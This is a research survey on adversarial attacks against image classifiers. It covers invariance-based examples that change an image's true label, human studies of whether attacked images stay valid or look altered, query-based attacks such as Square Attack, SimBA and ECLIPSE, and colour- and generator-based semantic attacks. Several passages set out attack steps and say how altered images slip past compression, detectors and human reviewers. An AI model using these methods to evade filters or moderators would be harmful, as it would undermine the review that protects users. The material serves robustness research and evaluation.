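When pixel values range from 0 to 1, an L-infinity budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any image into a uniform grey one with every value at 0.5. The same grey image can therefore be made from a 3 or from an 8, and no classifier can give it the original label in both cases. This is true regardless of how people would judge the grey image.

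### Turning one digit into another

Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels. They chose it because it was the only image dataset on which models had become robust to large perturbations. Their program works as follows:

1. Take a digit, such as an 8, and search the training images of other digits for the closest match, allowing small shifts and rotations. The match might be a 3.
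2. Under an L-infinity limit, move the 8 towards the 3, using the full budget of 0.3 or 0.4.
3. Under a limit on the number of changed pixels, group the pixels where the two digits differ into clusters, and copy only some of these clusters into the 8.

The program made 100 images for each type of limit, and a team member made others by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image gave it the same new label.

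| Limit | Made by the program | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Number of changed pixels (26 on average in successful images) | 55% | – |
| L-infinity norm of 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L-infinity norm of 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

All the raters agreed on 98 of 100 unaltered digits, so the disagreement with the original labels comes from the alterations. The difference between 37% and 88% shows that the program missed many of the class changes possible within the limit.

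Tramèr and colleagues then tested several models on the images to which people now gave a new label. The table shows how often each model's prediction matched that label.

| Model | Few pixels changed | L-infinity 0.3 | L-infinity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained, L-infinity budget of 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarially trained, L2 budget of 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
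| Binary-ABS, which makes pixels black or white | 47% | 0% | 8% |

The 0% agreement with people for the network trained with an L-infinity budget of 0.3 is the clearest case, because the images stay within the range that the network was trained to resist. The ordinary network agreed with people on only 33% of the same images, so adversarial training is not the only cause. The number of images is small. But when Tramèr and colleagues trained networks with budgets from 0 to 0.4, agreement with people fell as the budget grew, including at budgets below 0.1.

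A mathematical guarantee that a model will keep an image's original label doesn't help if the change to the image makes that label wrong. One defence came with a correct proof that, for 87% of test digits, no change of up to 0.4 could make the model give a wrong answer, assuming that the original label stays true. On the program's 100 images at that limit, the model kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it agreed with them 12% of the time.

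A model this rigid can still do well on ordinary test images if the dataset contains a shortcut. Suppose the true class depends only on the sign of a value x₁, which is either +½ or −½. Another value, x₂, is either +1 or −1 and almost always has the same sign as x₁ in the dataset. A classifier that uses only x₂ gets nearly every test image right, and no change smaller than 1 alters its answer. But a change slightly larger than ½ can flip the sign of x₁ and therefore the true class. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels may be such a shortcut, since it predicts an 8 fairly well in the dataset but not in handwriting generally.

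Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, found the same trade-off in another digit network. After adversarial training with an L-infinity budget of 0.3, its accuracy on the handmade images fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. Training a network on both kinds of adversarial image at once, with the invariance-based ones labeled by ten people, reduced the trade-off. That network correctly classified 79.0% of ordinary adversarial images and 71.0% of the handmade images. The human labels were essential. When the team retrained the ordinary network with labels that the program had assigned, its accuracy on unaltered digits fell from 99.9% to 7.9%.

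### How often it happens at the usual CIFAR-10 budget

A budget of 0.3 or 0.4 can turn white paper mid-grey, so the digit experiments are weak evidence about the much smaller budgets used for photographs. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) made the main measurement at one of these smaller budgets in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained a CIFAR-10 network that classified a record 73.71% of 10,000 test images correctly under AutoAttack with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Their projections suggested that even unlimited data and computing would not raise accuracy under attack much beyond 90% with this kind of training. To find out why, they looked at the 2,629 images that the network got wrong.

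Three members of the research team and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, labelled each of these images and rated their confidence as low or high. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, or 28%, were invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same wrong label as the network. One altered image of a horse, for example, looks like a dog. The other invalid images were too unclear to identify.

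Removing the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% (7,371 of 10,000) to 79.49% (7,371 of 9,273). Assuming that people would correctly label every image the network got right, the estimated score for an average person rises from 90.46% to 96.46%. More than a quarter of the network's recorded errors may therefore be due to invalid images.

The exact number depends on how the researchers defined validity. Two lucky guesses can make an image valid under their rule, but an image can also count as invalid when people wouldn't have recognised the original. The network was 93.68% accurate on unaltered images, so it misclassified about 630 of them before any attack, and some of those were probably hard for people too. The attack did make the images harder to recognise, though, as the raters' average accuracy was 25% lower on the altered images than on the originals.

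Three raters from one team are too few for a precise estimate, and they knew they were looking at attacked images. The images are also tiny, so a small change can affect much of what identifies an object. The study also doesn't separate the results of Square Attack from AutoAttack's three white-box attacks. The 28% is therefore not an estimate for query-based attacks in general.

Adversarial training may also produce invalid images, since it alters images but keeps their original labels. Bartoldson and colleagues show an example in which the weaker attack used in training turned a horse into something between a horse and a dog, which the network then learns to classify as a horse.

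### Later evidence

Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, describes a much smaller test at the same budget. Fort attacked a defence that combines predictions made at several image resolutions, then showed two of the successful images to a lecture audience with a short list of possible labels. Most of the audience agreed with the model, seeing a road where the original showed a house and a mountain where it showed the sea. Because the test used only two images, both chosen by a co-author of the defence, it shows that such attacks can change what people see but cannot establish how often they do.

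The same note reports a programming error in an earlier attack on this defence. The attack measured each round's perturbation from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so changes could accumulate to 160/255, 20 times the limit. The damage was clearly visible in an altered image, so checking a few images by eye would probably have revealed the mistake.

In November 2026, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues tested larger images without a norm limit in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. Using only the networks' scores, they searched the inputs of an image generator for pictures that two of four adversarially trained ImageNet networks labelled differently. Sixty people then chose between the two labels for 1,008 of these pictures. Each network agreed with them on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures where it was one of the two, while a person's choice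 matched the majority of the other participants at least 85% of the time.

The average of 50% is unavoidable because the two networks always disagree and each person has to agree with one of them. But the experiment does show that none of the four networks was consistently closer to people than the others. Results for 17 other robust networks, which weren't used to make the pictures, are more informative. These networks agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time, and the more robust networks did no better. Robustness near ordinary photographs therefore doesn't ensure that a network places the boundary between classes where people do.

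*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) also used large, visible changes, designed to make a model keep its original label. On CIFAR-10, the attacked model remained 100% accurate, while the accuracy of a separate recognition model, used as a stand-in for people, fell to about 49%. A pilot with five people supported the result. Adversarial training did not reduce the attack's success. Most of these images probably became unrecognisable rather than turning into another class, so they do not quite match the case that Tramèr and colleagues describe.

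### When the model's "wrong" label is right

An attack can also get credit for causing an error when the model's new label is correct, as when a commercial service changes its label for a photograph of skiers from "skiing" to "snow". The same can happen on ImageNet, which gives each photograph only one label. A picture labelled "airliner" may also show a wing, in which case "wing" is also correct.

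Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, measured how often the new label a network gives an attacked image is relevant to it. They altered photographs from 20 ImageNet classes with a white-box attack of at most ten small steps, which reduced a ResNet-101's accuracy from 77.31% to 7.96%. Five people then judged whether the new label was relevant to each picture, and in 22% of cases at least four of them said it was. For example, the network relabelled a picture of a jeep with a red cross on it as "ambulance".

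If the same share applied to an attack with a recorded success rate of 100%, only about 78% of its successes would be real errors. A yes-or-no question may encourage people to accept a label they wouldn't choose themselves, but Stock and Cisse checked more than 500 answers and found almost no wrongly accepted labels when at least four people agreed.

The attack's labels are still more likely to be real errors than the network's ordinary mistakes are. On unaltered photographs, the ResNet-101's error rate fell from 22.69% to 9.47% when a label counted as correct if at least four people accepted it. People therefore accepted about 58% of the labels originally counted as errors, compared with 22% of the labels produced by the attack.

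Many of the remaining errors are small. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) used seven networks, making adversarial images on one and testing them on others. In 71% of successful cases, the new label was among the five that the network had ranked highest for the unaltered picture. The networks labeled about 85% of altered dog images as another kind of dog. If wrong labels were random, this would happen about 13% of the time, since 130 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are kinds of dog.

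Mistaking one dog breed for another is an error, unlike labelling a jeep with a red cross as an ambulance. Confusing breeds is much less serious than labelling a dog as a fire engine, but the success rate counts all three equally. Ozbulak and colleagues did not ask people whether the new labels fitted the images, so their figures show how similar the classes are but do not show how often the model was right. A targeted attack with an unrelated target class mostly avoids both problems, because an arbitrary label rarely fits the image.

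### Ordinary models and larger photographs

The strongest evidence that small perturbations change true labels comes from tiny images and robust models, so defenders of norm limits can argue that such changes are rare elsewhere. There is some support for this, because an L-infinity budget of ε can reduce the difference between an object and its background by at most 2ε. That is 80% of the range from black to white for a digit with a budget of 0.4, but only 10% for an ImageNet photograph with the usual budget of 0.05. An attack on the photograph can therefore erase faint details but not a dark bird against a bright sky.

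An L2 budget can be concentrated in one part of an image, but it can erase only a small object there. If an object differs from its background by 0.3 in each colour channel, a budget of 5 is enough to erase about 5² / (3 × 0.3²) ≈ 93 pixels, a patch of roughly 10 by 10 in a 224 by 224 image. That could remove a distant bird, but not one that fills the picture.

Adding a misleading pattern to an image can take a smaller perturbation than erasing an object from it. Tramèr and colleagues cite work by Kenneth Co and colleagues in which an L-infinity change of 16/255, or about 0.06, made a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, which is itself an ImageNet class. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) found that small-norm perturbations can strongly change what people see if the attacker designs them with an adversarially trained network. Perturbations designed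 with ordinary networks did not have this effect.

This difference is the best support for the reply. An ordinary network's decision boundary is usually so close to an image that an attack can cross it with patterns that mean nothing to people. Many such patterns don't affect a robust network, so a successful attack is more likely to change features that people also use. Bartoldson and colleagues also cite a 2018 experiment by Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues, in which images made with ordinary networks misled people who saw them only briefly, but generally not people who had enough time to look.

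People can often recognise larger pictures even after obvious changes. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people labelled photographs from ten ImageNet classes that an attack had covered with geometric patterns. They were more than 93% accurate at every level of difficulty. Whether people notice a change is a separate question. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), participants identified images with changes of 8/255 as altered more than 80% of the time.

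Most successful images from an untargeted query-based attack on an ordinary ImageNet network are probably valid. This is less safe to assume when the network is adversarially trained, or for targeted label-only attacks with large budgets. GuidedRay, for example, changes pixel values by up to 0.2 and starts in the direction of a picture from the target class, much as Tramèr and colleagues' program moves an 8 towards a 3. Human raters would be most useful for checking images in these two cases.

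The reply doesn't help with overlapping labels, which are a problem mainly on datasets like ImageNet and affect ordinary networks too. Evaluators could reduce this problem without human raters by listing every acceptable label for each photograph beforehand, or by counting an attack as successful only if the new label belongs to an unrelated class.

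## What do images made by query-based attacks look like to people?

The attack's search method and the size of the perturbation both affect how visible an alteration is. At the same L-infinity budget, one attack can produce an image that most people accept as an ordinary photograph, while another produces one that looks obviously damaged. The stopping point also matters, because a label-only attack that runs out of queries can leave something like a double exposure.

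### The marks that each search leaves

Andriushchenko and colleagues' Square Attack starts with thin vertical stripes and changes almost every pixel value by the maximum allowed, epsilon. At the usual epsilon of 0.05, neighbouring stripes shifted in opposite directions differ by an extra 0.1, or about 25 of the 255 brightness levels. Images that fool the model early show mostly stripes, while those that take longer become patchworks of coloured squares. The L2 version concentrates its changes in a few high-contrast blotches.

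SimBA changes one colour of one pixel at a time, which leaves speckle. Guo and colleagues used a step of 0.2, so each accepted change moves a value by 51 levels. Their average L2 norm of 3.98 corresponds to about 400 such changes in a photograph of 50,176 pixels. SimBA-DCT takes steps of the same L2 length but spreads each one across the whole image in a wave pattern, so no pixel value moves by more than about half a level per step. The waves add up to faint, cloudy variations in brightness and colour.

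If the Boundary Attack or HopSkipJump stops early, traces of its starting image remain. In untargeted attacks, HopSkipJump mixes random noise into the original until the label changes, so the traces look like grain. In targeted attacks, they look like a faint copy of the target-class photograph the attack started from.

When Liu and colleagues blended a random image of another class into the original, the label changed at an average L-infinity distance of 0.36. Two images can differ by at most 1 in any pixel value, so the second image must make up at least 36% of the blend on average, and most people would probably see both images.

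### Paying for a less visible change with queries

An L2 distance is easier to picture as a change in brightness levels. For a distance d and an image with n pixel values, Chen and colleagues use this conversion:

average change in levels = 255 · d / √n

Liu and colleagues' blends had an average L2 distance of 55.2 from the originals, equivalent to a root-mean-square change of about 36 levels in a 224 by 224 colour image. This measure gives large changes extra weight and does not depend on where the changes are, so a small bright patch and a faint change to the whole picture can have the same value.

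The table converts the median distances from Chen and colleagues' ImageNet experiments into levels.

| Attack | Goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | Untargeted | 24 | 21 | 1.8 |
| HopSkipJump | Untargeted | 6.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Boundary Attack | Targeted | 58 | 54 | 27 |
| HopSkipJump | Targeted | 47 | 25 | 7.2 |

After 1,000 queries, a typical targeted HopSkipJump image is still farther from the original than Liu and colleagues' starting images are on average. Those starting images are blends that could have any wrong label, whereas a targeted image has to stay in one particular class.

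Chen and colleagues judged that untargeted attacks on ImageNet produced good results after about 1,000 queries, while targeted attacks needed 10,000 to 20,000. On the much smaller images of CIFAR-10, about 500 queries were enough for an untargeted attack and 1,000 to 2,000 for a targeted one. These figures are based on the attack designers' own impressions of sample images, not on a survey.

When Brendel and colleagues attacked Clarifai's commercial models, some of the final images had slightly noticeable noise, but most were hard to tell apart from the originals.

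A query count means little without the size of the perturbation. Square Attack's average on ResNet-50, for example, rose from 73 queries to 652 when the limit on perturbation size fell to about a third. Two attacks can also need very different numbers of queries to reach the same perturbation size. On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump brought every pixel value to within 8/255 of the original for about 70% of images after 1,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to do the same.

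The usual limits also differ more than they appear to. An L-infinity limit of 0.05 lets an attack change every pixel value by nearly 13 levels, compared with 4 or 8 in common robustness tests. An L2 limit of 5 on an ImageNet photograph allows an average change of only 3.3 levels. An attack that succeeds within 100 queries under the L-infinity limit may leave a much more visible change than one that needs 1,000 under the L2 limit.

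### A survey of four attacks

Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, compared the appearance of images from four score-based attacks. They also tested whether the images still worked after compression and whether a program could detect them. Each attack altered photographs of cats until a ResNet152V2 network labelled them "dog". Three of the attacks were SimBA, SimBA-DCT and Square Attack. The fourth was their own, ECLIPSE, which works as follows:

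1. Use a surrogate model to make a heatmap of the parts of the picture that matter most for its classification.
2. Choose random pixel values, change each one separately, and record how much the target model's score for "dog" changes. As the attack goes on, choose them from an ever smaller area around the hottest parts of the map.
3. Blur the measured slopes, so that pixels without a measurement take on values from their neighbours.
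4. Change the image in the direction of the blurred slopes, within the perturbation budget, and keep the result if the score for "dog" rises.
5. Stop when that score exceeds 0.5.

In the survey, 127 people looked at pictures one at a time, some altered and some not, and rated how altered each one seemed, from 0 ("not altered") through 1 ("slightly visible") to 3 ("very much visible"). The first results column below gives the share of 0 and 1 ratings. The other two columns come from separate tests on 150 images per attack.

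| Attack | Rated unaltered or slightly altered, limit 0.05 | Survived JPEG compression, limit 0.1 | Automatic detection score, limit 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA-DCT | 82% | 1.3% | 0.73 |
| ECLIPSE | 63% | 18.7% | 0.50 |
| SimBA | 27% | 2.0% | 0.63 |
| Square Attack | 9% | 15.3% | 0.96 |

All four attacks in the survey had the same L-infinity budget, so the budget alone can't explain why the results ranged from 9% to 82%. Square Attack changes almost every pixel by the maximum allowed, while SimBA-DCT can fool a model while changing most pixels much less. For SimBA and Square Attack, more than half of the participants considered the alterations "very much visible".

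A rating of 1 still means the person noticed something, so the 82% includes images that did not pass as untouched. However, the ratings for SimBA-DCT were very similar to those for unaltered photographs. People who had never heard of adversarial examples gave higher ratings to every kind of image, including the unaltered ones, so the ratings partly measure suspicion. The ratings put the attacks in the same order for people with and without a scientific or technical background.

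The comparison is somewhat unfair to Square Attack, which uses its whole perturbation budget by design and isn't designed to make its changes less visible. An attacker who cared about appearance could give it a smaller budget and accept more queries. The gap would probably be narrower if each attack used the smallest budget that worked.

### What compression and detectors do to the images

Many websites convert uploaded pictures to JPEG, a format that saves space by discarding fine detail. Panebianco and colleagues counted an image as surviving if compression lowered the score for "dog" by less than 0.05. 28 of 150 ECLIPSE images survived, compared with 23 for Square Attack, 3 for SimBA and 2 for SimBA-DCT. They attribute the two higher counts to coarser patterns, since ECLIPSE blurs its slopes and Square Attack changes whole squares of pixels.

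SimBA-DCT's patterns are also coarse, but they are too faint for people to notice, and JPEG's rounding probably removes them for the same reason.

According to the paper's conclusion, ECLIPSE succeeds after compression in 89% of cases, compared with 27% for Square Attack. These figures are the shares of images whose score fell by less than 0.3. ECLIPSE stops as soon as the score passes 0.5, so an image counted as a success may end up at about 0.2, which is often too low for "dog" to remain the top label. On the survival rate of 18.7%, a stricter measure, ECLIPSE leads Square Attack by only five images.

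The automatic detector measured the strength of each wave pattern in an image. Its score in the table is the chance that it ranks a random altered image as more suspicious than a random unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Square Attack's stripes leave strong high-frequency traces, and the detector caught 91% of its images. SimBA-DCT leaves a block of extra energy in the low frequencies, from which the detector caught 47% of its images, even though people hardly noticed the changes. The detector missed almost all of ECLIPSE's images, but it was a simple classifier, and a stronger one might find traces that it missed.

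ECLIPSE needs more queries to achieve this balance, with a median of 8,125 per image. Square Attack needed far fewer but failed on 13 of the 150 images. Panebianco and colleagues also tested ECLIPSE with parts removed. Without the blur, the median rose to 12,870 queries and only one image in 150 survived compression. But more than half of the participants in a second survey found the blurred version more visible. Removing the surrogate's heatmap raised the median to 9,880 queries and made the images easier for the detector to find, but over 60% of participants saw no difference.

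These results come from one pair of classes and one target model, and the researchers were testing their own attack against three others. They recruited participants through a student mailing list and social media, and most were probably under 30. The survey used half the perturbation limit (epsilon) of the other tests, so the perturbations in the ECLIPSE images that withstood compression and detection may be more visible than those in the images people rated. The most reliable finding is that visibility differs greatly between attacks at the same epsilon, because it doesn't depend on how well ECLIPSE performs.

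### How large a change people can detect

The survey in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* varied the size of the change to the images. It asked 330 people whether photographs of birds, each 224 by 224 pixels, had been altered. Each person saw ten photographs in their original form and four altered copies of each.

| L-infinity limit | Brightness levels | How often people noticed |
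|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 1 | Almost never |
| 2/255 | 2 | Rarely |
| 4/255 | 4 | More than half of the time |
| 8/255 | 8 | More than 80% of the time |

People missed nearly all the changes of 1/255, so they can't have scored well at 8/255 mainly by calling every picture altered, even though four fifths of the pictures were. The survey did make detection easier than it would be in ordinary life, because people first saw examples of altered pictures, were told what to look for, and saw the same bird several times.

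Query-based attacks usually limit the perturbation to 0.05, which is more than one and a half times the size that these people noticed over 80% of the time. A trained and attentive viewer would therefore probably spot many images perturbed up to that limit.

There is no single threshold, however, because the pattern matters too. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tested an attack on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Participants who knew they were looking for alterations sorted 25 altered and 25 unaltered images. They flagged only 42% of the altered images at 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. The rate at 8/255 is about a third of the rate for birds at the same epsilon, though the two surveys also used different pictures and instructions.

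A second test in the same paper held these conditions constant. Ten people each saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, all at 16/255, and had to pick the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the AnyAttack images, 54% of the SSA-CWA images, and about 30% of the images from each of two versions of the paper's own attack. Because everyone had to pick half of the images, these figures rank the attacks but do not show how often people would notice the changes unprompted.

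Image size also affects how visible the changes are. In *GreedyPixel* (2025), thirty people judged whether altered images were indistinguishable from the originals, and they found changes easier to see in the small images of CIFAR-10 than in the larger ones of ImageNet. Changes were also easier to see when the attack had no limit on how far it could move each pixel value, both for the paper's own black-box attack and for BruSLe, which changes only a small number of pixels. Limiting the number of changed pixels therefore does little to hide a change if each pixel can take any colour.

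Fazlija and colleagues found from more than 30,000 ratings that people easily distinguished real photographs from images made by unrestricted attacks, although earlier papers had described the changes these attacks make as imperceptible. They also found preliminary evidence that the attacks that fool models most often are not the hardest for people to notice.

### Noticing a change without misreading the picture

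None of these surveys asked whether the altered image still showed the same object. A person who rates Square Attack's stripes "very much visible" can usually still see, for example, a cat behind them. If so, the image is valid and the model is wrong to label it "dog". Most images with noticeable changes are probably valid in this sense, because stripes, speckle and faint waves leave the outlines and main colours of a large object in place.

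A blend of two photographs is different, because people can also recognise what the second photograph shows. In the attack that moves from a Dalmatian towards a cat, the model's label is wrong only once the cat dominates the image. Brendel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that "adversarial" in their method means only that the image meets the attacker's criterion, and that the model's label may make perfect sense to people.

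The perturbation limit determines how much of the second picture can remain in a successful adversarial image. GuidedRay's targeted limit of 0.2 is enough to leave the second picture faint but recognisable, while at 0.05 it would be much fainter.

An unnoticed change can also alter the true label. If an attack turns a blurry horse into an equally blurry dog, as happened with some of the invalid images on CIFAR-10, a person who never saw the original may have no reason to suspect a change. Evaluators need to ask people both what a picture shows and whether it looks altered, because the first question alone would miss the stripes and the second alone would miss this case.

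### When visibility matters

Visibility matters most when a person looks at the image before the model's answer takes effect. A clerk comparing a passport photograph with the applicant, or a moderator reviewing a reported picture, might reject an image with coloured stripes regardless of the classifier's output. The bird survey's designers similarly argue that small perturbations are more dangerous than large ones where human operators work alongside a model, because even untrained operators can usually recognise a large perturbation as the cause of a mistake.

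Human review is still a weak defence if altered pictures are rare. Suppose one upload in 1,000 is altered, and a reviewer notices 80% of altered pictures but wrongly suspects 5% of ordinary ones. Among 1,000 uploads, the reviewer would suspect about 50 ordinary pictures and, on average, 0.8 altered ones. Grain and blocky patches also occur in ordinary photographs, especially after heavy compression, so a reviewer may attribute a visible change to a poor camera.

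A visible perturbation hardly matters when no one looks at the image, as with an automatic filter, or when viewers don't mind it, as with the pirated boxing match. An attacker can then use a large perturbation and make fewer queries. Even when the attacker has to fool a person, only the final image needs to look innocent. The images queried before it can be as distorted as the search requires, unless the service's staff review their records.

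## Can the search be confined to changes that keep an image's meaning?

Pixel norms are a poor guide to meaning, so some attacks instead search over a picture's colours, attributes such as hair colour, or the internal variables of an image generator. These searches are meant to make every candidate a plausible picture of the same thing, however many pixel values change. They avoid the stripes and speckle of pixel attacks, but they can still change the true label, and people usually notice the result.

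### Changing only the colours

Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, describe the simplest attack of this kind. It represents each pixel by its hue (the position on the colour wheel), its saturation (how strong the colour is) and its value (the largest of the red, green and blue values). Each trial shifts the hue of every pixel by the same random amount δ_H and the saturation by δ_S:

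- new hue = (hue + δ_H) mod 1
- new saturation = saturation + δ_S, limited to the range from 0 to 1
- new value = old value

The attack makes up to 1,000 trials and stops at the first wrong label, so it needs no scores. It allows any hue shift throughout, but the range of saturation shifts starts at zero and widens gradually, so the attack tries small saturation changes first.

On CIFAR-10, the attack reduced a network's accuracy from 93.6% to 5.7%, a success rate of about 94%. It fooled the network on more than 14% of images with a single query. An adversarially trained network fell from 87.3% to 8.4%, because its training covered only small pixel changes. Training on colour-shifted images kept accuracy under attack at 69.1%. Targeted attacks succeeded only 35.4% of the time, because the attacker can vary just two numbers.

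Hosseini and Poovendran argue that these images keep their meaning because people recognise objects mainly by shape. That is reasonable for CIFAR-10, where no class depends on colour, but ImageNet has classes such as "green lizard". Keeping the value fixed doesn't always preserve shapes either. Pure red and white both have a value of 1, so if the saturation falls to zero, white letters on a red sign disappear.

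ColorFool, which Ali Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues published in 2020, makes large colour changes only in regions where many colours look natural, such as walls, and not on skin or sky. It tries colours at random and needs only the classifier's predicted label.

### Searching inside a generator

A generator can edit attributes that people can name. *SemanticAdv* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) used one to add or remove 17 attributes of faces, such as glasses or pale skin, so that a face-recognition model identified the person as someone else. The attack succeeded 0.08% of the time when a single number controlled the blend between the original and the edited face, but almost every time when it could set the blend separately at each point of the generator's internal feature map. With that much freedom, the attack can change more than the chosen attribute. The same problem applies to query-based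 searches, although *SemanticAdv* uses gradients from a surrogate model instead of queries.

Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2020), in *AdvFlow*, searched inside a normalising flow, a generator f that turns a list of random numbers z into a picture and can also run backwards. The attack works as follows:

1. Run the flow backwards on the original image to find its numbers, and use them as the starting point μ.
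2. Draw 20 noisy copies of μ, turn each into a picture, and bring every pixel value back to within 8/255 of the original.
3. Query the pictures, and use NES, the gradient estimate from noisy copies, to move μ in the direction that lowers the margin.
4. Repeat for up to 10,000 queries.

A small change δ_z to the numbers changes the picture by approximately

δ ≈ J δ_z

where J contains the slopes of every pixel value with respect to every number in z. One number affects many pixels together, so even independent noise in z produces changes that follow the structures in the picture.

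The attack succeeded on 99.4% of images against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, but needed 949 queries on average, compared with 238 for a similar attack on the pixels. Against three adversarially trained networks, it succeeded on 40% to 41% of images, slightly more than the pixel attack's 37% to 39%, and needed about half as many queries. The query averages cover only images on which every attack in the comparison succeeded.

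AdvFlow is not truly an unrestricted attack because it limits changes to 8/255. Its flow can also produce unnatural images, since it can run backwards on any image, even a noisy one, so every image corresponds to some list of numbers. Searching near the original makes structured changes more likely but doesn't guarantee them.

Latent-HSJA, which Dongbin Na and colleagues published in 2022, needs only the classifier's predicted labels. It runs HopSkipJump, an attack that follows the decision boundary, on the internal variables of a GAN, a generator trained to make pictures that another network can't tell from real ones.

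The diffusion attack that Chen and colleagues published in November 2026 uses scores. Diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion produce pictures by removing noise in steps, and the attack alters the picture between those steps:

1. Compress the photograph and run the last five of 20 noise-removal steps backwards. This gives a noisy version from which the generator can redraw the photograph.
2. Alter the noisy version with a score-based attack that tries to raise the score of the strongest wrong class.
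3. Let the generator remove one step of noise, and attack again.
4. After the last step, convert the result back into an image.

This makes six rounds of at most 60 or 120 queries each, or 360 or 720 in total. There is no limit on the final pixel changes. With 360 queries, the best of six search methods reduced the average accuracy of eleven classifiers from 89.4% to 21.3%. With 720 queries, it reduced accuracy to 12.1%, a success rate of about 86%. On four adversarially trained networks, 720 queries reduced average accuracy from 83.2% to 9.6%.

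Chen and colleagues also adapted Latent-HSJA to Stable Diffusion and ran both attacks on ResNet-50. The table reports FID, a common automatic measure of how much a set of images differs from real photographs. Lower is better, and the unaltered images score 57.8.

| Attack | Queries | Accuracy left | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent-HSJA, labels only | 360 | 37.9% | 67.5 |
| Latent-HSJA, labels only | 720 | 39.4% | 66.0 |
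| Latent-HSJA, labels only | 7,200 | 45.2% | 60.9 |
| Diffusion attack, scores | 360 | 20.8% | 59.6 |
| Diffusion attack, scores | 720 | 10.3% | 59.6 |

Latent-HSJA seems to get worse with more queries because its images lie on the decision boundary. As they get closer to the original, the classifier labels more of them correctly again once they are saved as 8-bit files. An attacker could probably avoid much of this by stopping slightly beyond the boundary.

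### Why a plausible picture can be invalid

A generator trained on photographs can make a picture of a dog as convincing as one of a cat. If the classifier labeled every picture the generator can make as people would, an attack could succeed only by changing what the picture shows. As a classifier gets better on natural-looking pictures, a larger share of recorded successes is therefore likely to be invalid. Hosseini and Poovendran pointed out in 2018 that natural-looking adversarial images made with GANs may belong to a different class from the original.

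This drift can happen in one version of Chen and colleagues' attack, in which the generator also steers each noise-removal step towards the strongest wrong class. If the classifier's second choice for a cat is "dog", the generator starts adding dog features to the image. At the strongest setting, average accuracy fell to 6.1% after about 720 queries, half the figure without steering, but FID rose from 59.6 to 67.4. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that strong steering can introduce features of the competing class, so they offer an alternative that slightly changes the numerical form of the generator's text prompt. This reduced accuracy to 15.4% with about 665 queries, and the FID was 60.1.

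They also ran the attack on a simple two-dimensional problem with three classes. Without steering, it fooled the classifier in only 10 of 100 runs, because each noise-removal step pulled the point back towards its original class. With steering, it succeeded every time. But that pull also kept the point in its class, and the classifier had learned from samples of the same three classes, so some of the steered successes probably crossed the true boundary between classes as well as the classifier's.

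An attack can also disrupt the generator instead of fooling the classifier. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, explain that when an attack optimises an image through all of a diffusion model's steps, the generator may stop following its instructions. If the attacker asks for a cat and the generator produces something else, the classifier makes no mistake by not labelling the image "cat".

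None of the five query-based attacks came with a test of what people saw in the altered images. Hosseini and Poovendran relied on their own impression of sample images. Dolatabadi and colleagues used programs that detect adversarial images. On CIFAR-10, one detector ranked an altered image as more suspicious than an ordinary one 98% of the time for the pixel attack but only 67% of the time for AdvFlow. This shows that AdvFlow's images are statistically closer to ordinary ones than the pixel attack's are, but not that they keep their meaning.

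Chen and colleagues used ten automatic measures of image quality. According to Fazlija and colleagues, the papers on ColorFool and Latent-HSJA also used only automatic measures. Qiu and colleagues asked 77 people whether their edited pictures of faces looked reasonable, but did not ask whom the pictures showed.

### Testing the images on people

Fazlija and colleagues designed SCOOTER to test unrestricted attacks with human participants. Its definition sets three conditions: the true label stays the same, the model gets it wrong, and the image looks about as unaltered as real images do. The definition also assumes that the original image has exactly one correct label and that the model classifies it correctly, which rules out successes that come from overlapping labels.

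The study tested three attacks that change colours and three that use diffusion models. Each targeted an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 2,966 single-object ImageNet photographs. The team invited 599 people. After tests for colour blindness, understanding and attention, 346 remained, in six groups with one attack each.

Each participant saw 50 real and 50 altered pictures, one at a time, and rated them from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). An attack passed if the average ratings for real and altered pictures differed by no more than 0.2. The team chose this margin because the average rating for real pictures varied by about that much between simulated groups of 50 participants.

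SCOOTER's statistical test starts by assuming that the ratings differ by more than 0.2, and an attack passes only if the data rule out a difference that large in either direction. With an ordinary test for a difference, a study with too few participants might find none and make a visible attack seem imperceptible.

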